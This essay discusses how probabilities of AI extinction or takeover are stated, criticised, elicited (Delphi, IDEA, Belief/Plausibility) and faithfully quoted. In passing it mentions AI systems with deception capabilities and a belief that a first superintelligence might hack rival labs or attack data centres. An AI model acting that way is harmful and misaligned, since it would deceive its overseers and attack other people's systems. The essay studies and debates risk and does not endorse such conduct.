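In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses a number in a similar way to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. He doesn't need to know the total risk for this calculation, and he says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. But he doesn't show that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, and the size of the reduction may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor needn't object to this use of a number, since Gowers is deciding how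 to spend his own time rather than setting policy.

Some safety researchers don't want to give a number. When an interviewer asked Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he declined because he wasn't very confident in his answer. He added that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

### The critics of 2026

Hubinger's September 2026 post moved the argument from forums to the public, where most people don't know that researchers often give probabilities for their guesses. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) says that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He writes that no field has a record of predicting AI extinction, and that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019. Gold doesn't object to warning people, but thinks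 a warning doesn't need a made-up probability.

*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why listeners might make this mistake. Most of the probabilities they come across are rain forecasts, polls and the odds of surviving surgery, which come from established procedures. You would be angry if your financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing and later admitted to having guessed, even if the guess was honest. Valentine considers several other ways for researchers to describe the danger, but finds a drawback in each. For example, "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate.

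Shendruk complains that Hubinger's 10% estimate "sounds scientific", but also changes its meaning by describing it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Hubinger had said "within the next decade".

In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable". That description doesn't fit Hubinger's version, which specifies an event and a period. But human survival to late 2036 wouldn't show whether 10% was a reasonable estimate.

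The software engineer Bryan Cantrill objects to spreading fear. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), he describes how he and some friends, as students, ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, tore out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. Cantrill says that experts hold the public's trust and must be most careful when they raise an alarm (quoted in Willison, 2026). He notes that Coxon mentions bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure without explaining them, and that Coxon isn't an expert on either.

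The story shows how hard it is to take back an alarm, but Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The demand for expertise is also hard to meet, because nobody is an expert on every step. A biologist could judge the bioweapons but perhaps not the AI. Cantrill is more convincing when he says that the people making the claim have to explain it. Hubinger's two posts did so only in outline.

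### The case for telling people

The case for disclosure holds even if the 10% is inaccurate. If the scientists developing a drug privately thought it had a 10% chance of killing everyone who took it, patients and regulators would want to know, even if the scientists turned out to be wrong. People who never agreed to the risks of AI have at least as good a claim to know what its developers believe. According to Axios, many people described Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. Calling it a gaffe assumes that he should have kept his opinion to himself.

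These beliefs also help explain what AI companies do. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all other AI research, by hacking rival labs or even attacking their data centres. Someone who believes this, and thinks she can make her own AI safe, has a strong reason to work as hard as she can to be first. A government trying to slow such people down needs to know what they believe, whether or not they are right.

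The public also learns more from a number than from "I'm worried", because a worried person might think the chance is 1% or 50%. When Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. That gap may explain much of their disagreement about policy, though people who dislike regulation may also be more inclined to believe a low number.

Alexander compares quoting Bengio's 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. From either, you can learn that a knowledgeable person has reasons you can look up, but neither is an argument. The comparison makes Bengio's number sound stronger than it is, because climatologists largely agree and can test their models against measurements. The 20% is still an accurate report of what Bengio believes, provided that the person quoting it says what it covers.

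If a reporter asks an expert how likely extinction is, and she has a number in mind but says only that AI is risky, she is holding back part of what she thinks. Gold would accept that, because he expects the number to mislead more people than it informs.

### Facts and standards

Researchers could test Gold's expectation by showing Hubinger's sentence to one group and a version without the number to another, then asking both what they think he believes and how he knows it. Other factual questions in the dispute include whether skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to forecasting catastrophe, whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk, and whether restricting AI would make it safer. The evidence on these questions may improve, though probably too slowly for the decisions governments face now.

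More evidence won't settle what counts as a good enough reason for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the estimate behind the restriction. In a footnote, they say this is why they discuss reasons an estimate might be too high but not reasons it might be too low.

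Someone who fears extinction can use almost the same principle against Narayanan and Kapoor. The belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it, yet they will die with everyone else if it is false. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government that lets a company build AI isn't forcing anyone to do anything, whereas one that bans it is. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 3% could disagree about whether that difference still matters when the people at risk can't opt out, because the answer depends on what governments owe their citizens.

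## How can an estimate be collected and quoted with its reasoning?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to give reasons that citizens can examine, and Cantrill wants anyone who raises an alarm to explain it. Many well-known estimates of the probability of AI extinction meet neither demand. Someone collecting estimates can ask experts for their reasons as well as their numbers, and a writer quoting them can include both.

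### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s to collect expert opinions. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its basic features: the experts don't learn who gave which answer, they answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's opinions after each one, and the result is a statistic such as the median. Their answers usually move closer together between rounds.

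*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the version in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. This can correct mistakes, but it puts pressure only on people who disagree with the majority, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the group is right.

IDEA, a newer version of Delphi, doesn't aim for agreement. The letters stand for "Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it. Applied to AI extinction, it might go like this:

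1. The organisers define the event. They could ask for the probability that on 1 January 2100 fewer than 5,000 people are alive and AI is the main cause. At least two specialists check the draft question for ambiguities.
2. Each participant answers privately and gives reasons. For a probability, she gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess. Starting with the extremes makes her consider how she could be wrong before she settles on a number.
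3. The organisers show everyone the answers and comments, under code names.
4. The participants discuss them. A facilitator asks what could happen that would make the estimates high or low, and clears up any differences in how people understood the question.
5. Everyone answers again, privately.
6. The organisers combine the second answers, usually by taking the mean, and publish the individual answers next to the result, with the reasons and a record of the process.

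Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, since larger groups are hardly more accurate. Preparation takes from two weeks to four months, and the rounds take another two to six weeks.

One person's mistake can badly distort a mean. In an example from the guide, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey of a reef would find per two-minute tow. All but one person said 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the 0.14 that the survey found.

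*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which adapts IDEA to AI, uses the median of the first answers instead, so one extreme answer has much less effect. But an extreme p(doom) may be a considered opinion rather than a mistake, and a median would hide it, which is a good reason to publish every answer.

### Does this make estimates more accurate?

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so using a structured method may matter more than which one is used.

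The starfish question came from a larger test of IDEA. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and scored their predictions on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 44 people who revised at least one best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. In the second round, six of the eight groups did better than three-quarters of the individuals.

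Much of the groups' advantage existed before any discussion, because averaging cancels individual errors. Discussion improved the groups' own accuracy only slightly, and two of the eight groups got worse. The test had no control group, so people may have improved partly because they had a second chance to think. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about relying on one famous expert.

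Researchers have also used IDEA to predict whether a scientific finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), participants were right about 84% of 25 findings, and those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. Results were much weaker for the 29 findings in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024). After discussion, experienced participants were right 61% of the time and beginners 69%. Nineteen of the findings held up, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time. Predictions from a separate survey, made without discussion, were right 72% of the time.

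A structured group is therefore likely to be more accurate than a typical individual, but discussion sometimes adds little. Discussion helps most clearly when people have misunderstood the question, as often happens with p(doom). Hemming and colleagues warn in their guide that a structured procedure doesn't guarantee accurate answers. When nobody can check the answers, they recommend giving the experts test questions, as Cooke's method does.

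### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them. The data are public.

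AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design, had the highest mean probability of catastrophic harm, at 21.5% without new precautions and about 12% with them. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%.

These figures are easy to misquote as probabilities of mass death or extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They acknowledge that the harms in one category may not be equally bad, and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

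Combining the 18 risks into one figure would also be a mistake. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this joint probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also say that the experts may be more worried than others in their field, because some volunteered and all rated only risks in their own areas.

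Their introduction shows how easily even careful researchers lose a detail. They write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI this century a roughly 3% chance, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was far lower.

Other researchers have applied IDEA to narrower questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking task an imaginary AI model could solve, then asked how likely criminals using that model would be to develop and deploy malware. Unlike AI extinction, malware attacks have already happened, so these experts have real cases to reason from.

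Recording the reasoning behind every estimate takes a lot of work, though. One model of ransomware attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) requires 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range, a confidence level and written reasons, and the process takes weeks or months. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as the panel, which would be much faster. But models trained on much the same text probably make many of the same errors, so a large panel of them might be only as informative as a few independent opinions.

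### Belief and Plausibility

Even a carefully collected probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

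The answers give three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. Belief is C, the weight of the evidence for the event. Plausibility is 1 − N, what the evidence against the event leaves open. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out I.

Lohn's die, described earlier, has one star, two blank sides and three unseen sides, so the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Three similar questions have different answers.

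| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How confident can you be that a star will come up? (Belief) | One of the six sides definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? (Probability) | One of the three sides you have seen has a star | 1/3 |
| How plausible is a star? (Plausibility) | Only two of the six sides definitely have no star | 4/6 |

In the same way, two experts who both give AI catastrophe a probability of 0.25 may be in very different positions.

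| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25 |

The expert in the top row thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome depends on chance, like the roll of a die whose sides she has seen. The expert in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way. A government that hears from him has a much stronger reason to pay for research, because new evidence could easily change his estimate.

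Lohn also shows that the two groups in the 2023 project, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could in theory have had the same Belief. The sceptics' 0.001 fits [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 0.25 fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case *against* catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for its Belief, but Lohn thinks the two probably did differ, given the arguments each group found convincing.

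Lohn's formula for probability can give strange results. Someone with a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, none against it and the rest ignorance, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives a more sensible 50% or so. But the same split gives 49.9% instead of 25% for the bottom row of the table, so that row matches a stated 25% only if the expert treats ignorance the way Lohn's formula does.

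Lohn's own main reservation is about combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 3% under Yager's rule, both standard methods. Dempster's rule drops the conflict between the experts and scales up what is left, while Yager's counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who have read the same articles about AI.

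Critics of the underlying theory have objected to such results for decades, and Lohn cites two of them, the computer scientists Lotfi Zadeh and Judea Pearl. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Pearl nevertheless thinks Belief and Plausibility are a good language for describing evidence.

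Lohn concedes that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities, and that experts may be worse at giving them because they have had less practice. He mainly aims to describe the risk more clearly, not to measure it more accurately. An interviewer can get much of that clarity by asking the two extra questions and publishing the answers in words, without calculating anything.

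### What a faithful quotation needs

Someone quoting an estimate can keep what the speaker said, but can't add reasoning the speaker never gave. A faithful quotation gives the exact words, including any "more than" or "I personally think", with the original date and setting. It states the event, the time horizon and any condition, and links to the reasoning. Michael Aird's database already records much of this. For a survey, readers also need to know who answered, how many people answered, and whether the figure is a mean or a median.

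If the speaker left something out, the writer should say so rather than guess. "She gave no date" is more useful than a plausible date she never mentioned.

Take the imaginary researcher whose p(doom) could be 40%, 20% or 10%, and suppose that she gives the 40% on a podcast.

| Element | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "If someone builds superintelligence in the next ten years, there's a 40% chance that AI takes over." |
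| Date and setting | A podcast interview in March 2026 |
| Event | AI takeover, whether or not people die |
| Time horizon | Ten years for building superintelligence, no limit for the takeover |
| Condition | Someone builds superintelligence within the ten years |
| Reasoning | A post in which she gives and explains all three of her probabilities |

A faithful way to quote her would be: "On a podcast in March 2026, she said that if someone builds superintelligence in the next ten years, 'there's a 40% chance that AI takes over', and she explains her reasoning in this post." The words "this post" would link to her explanation.

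It would be misleading to write, "An AI researcher says there is a 40% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years." She did give the 40% figure, but the sentence changes takeover to extinction, leaves out her condition and adds a deadline for extinction that she never gave.

A headline is too short for all six elements, but it can include the event and the condition: "40% chance of AI takeover if superintelligence arrives within ten years, researcher says". Researchers can help by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, since reporters may leave out anything in a separate post, as several did with Hubinger's follow-up.
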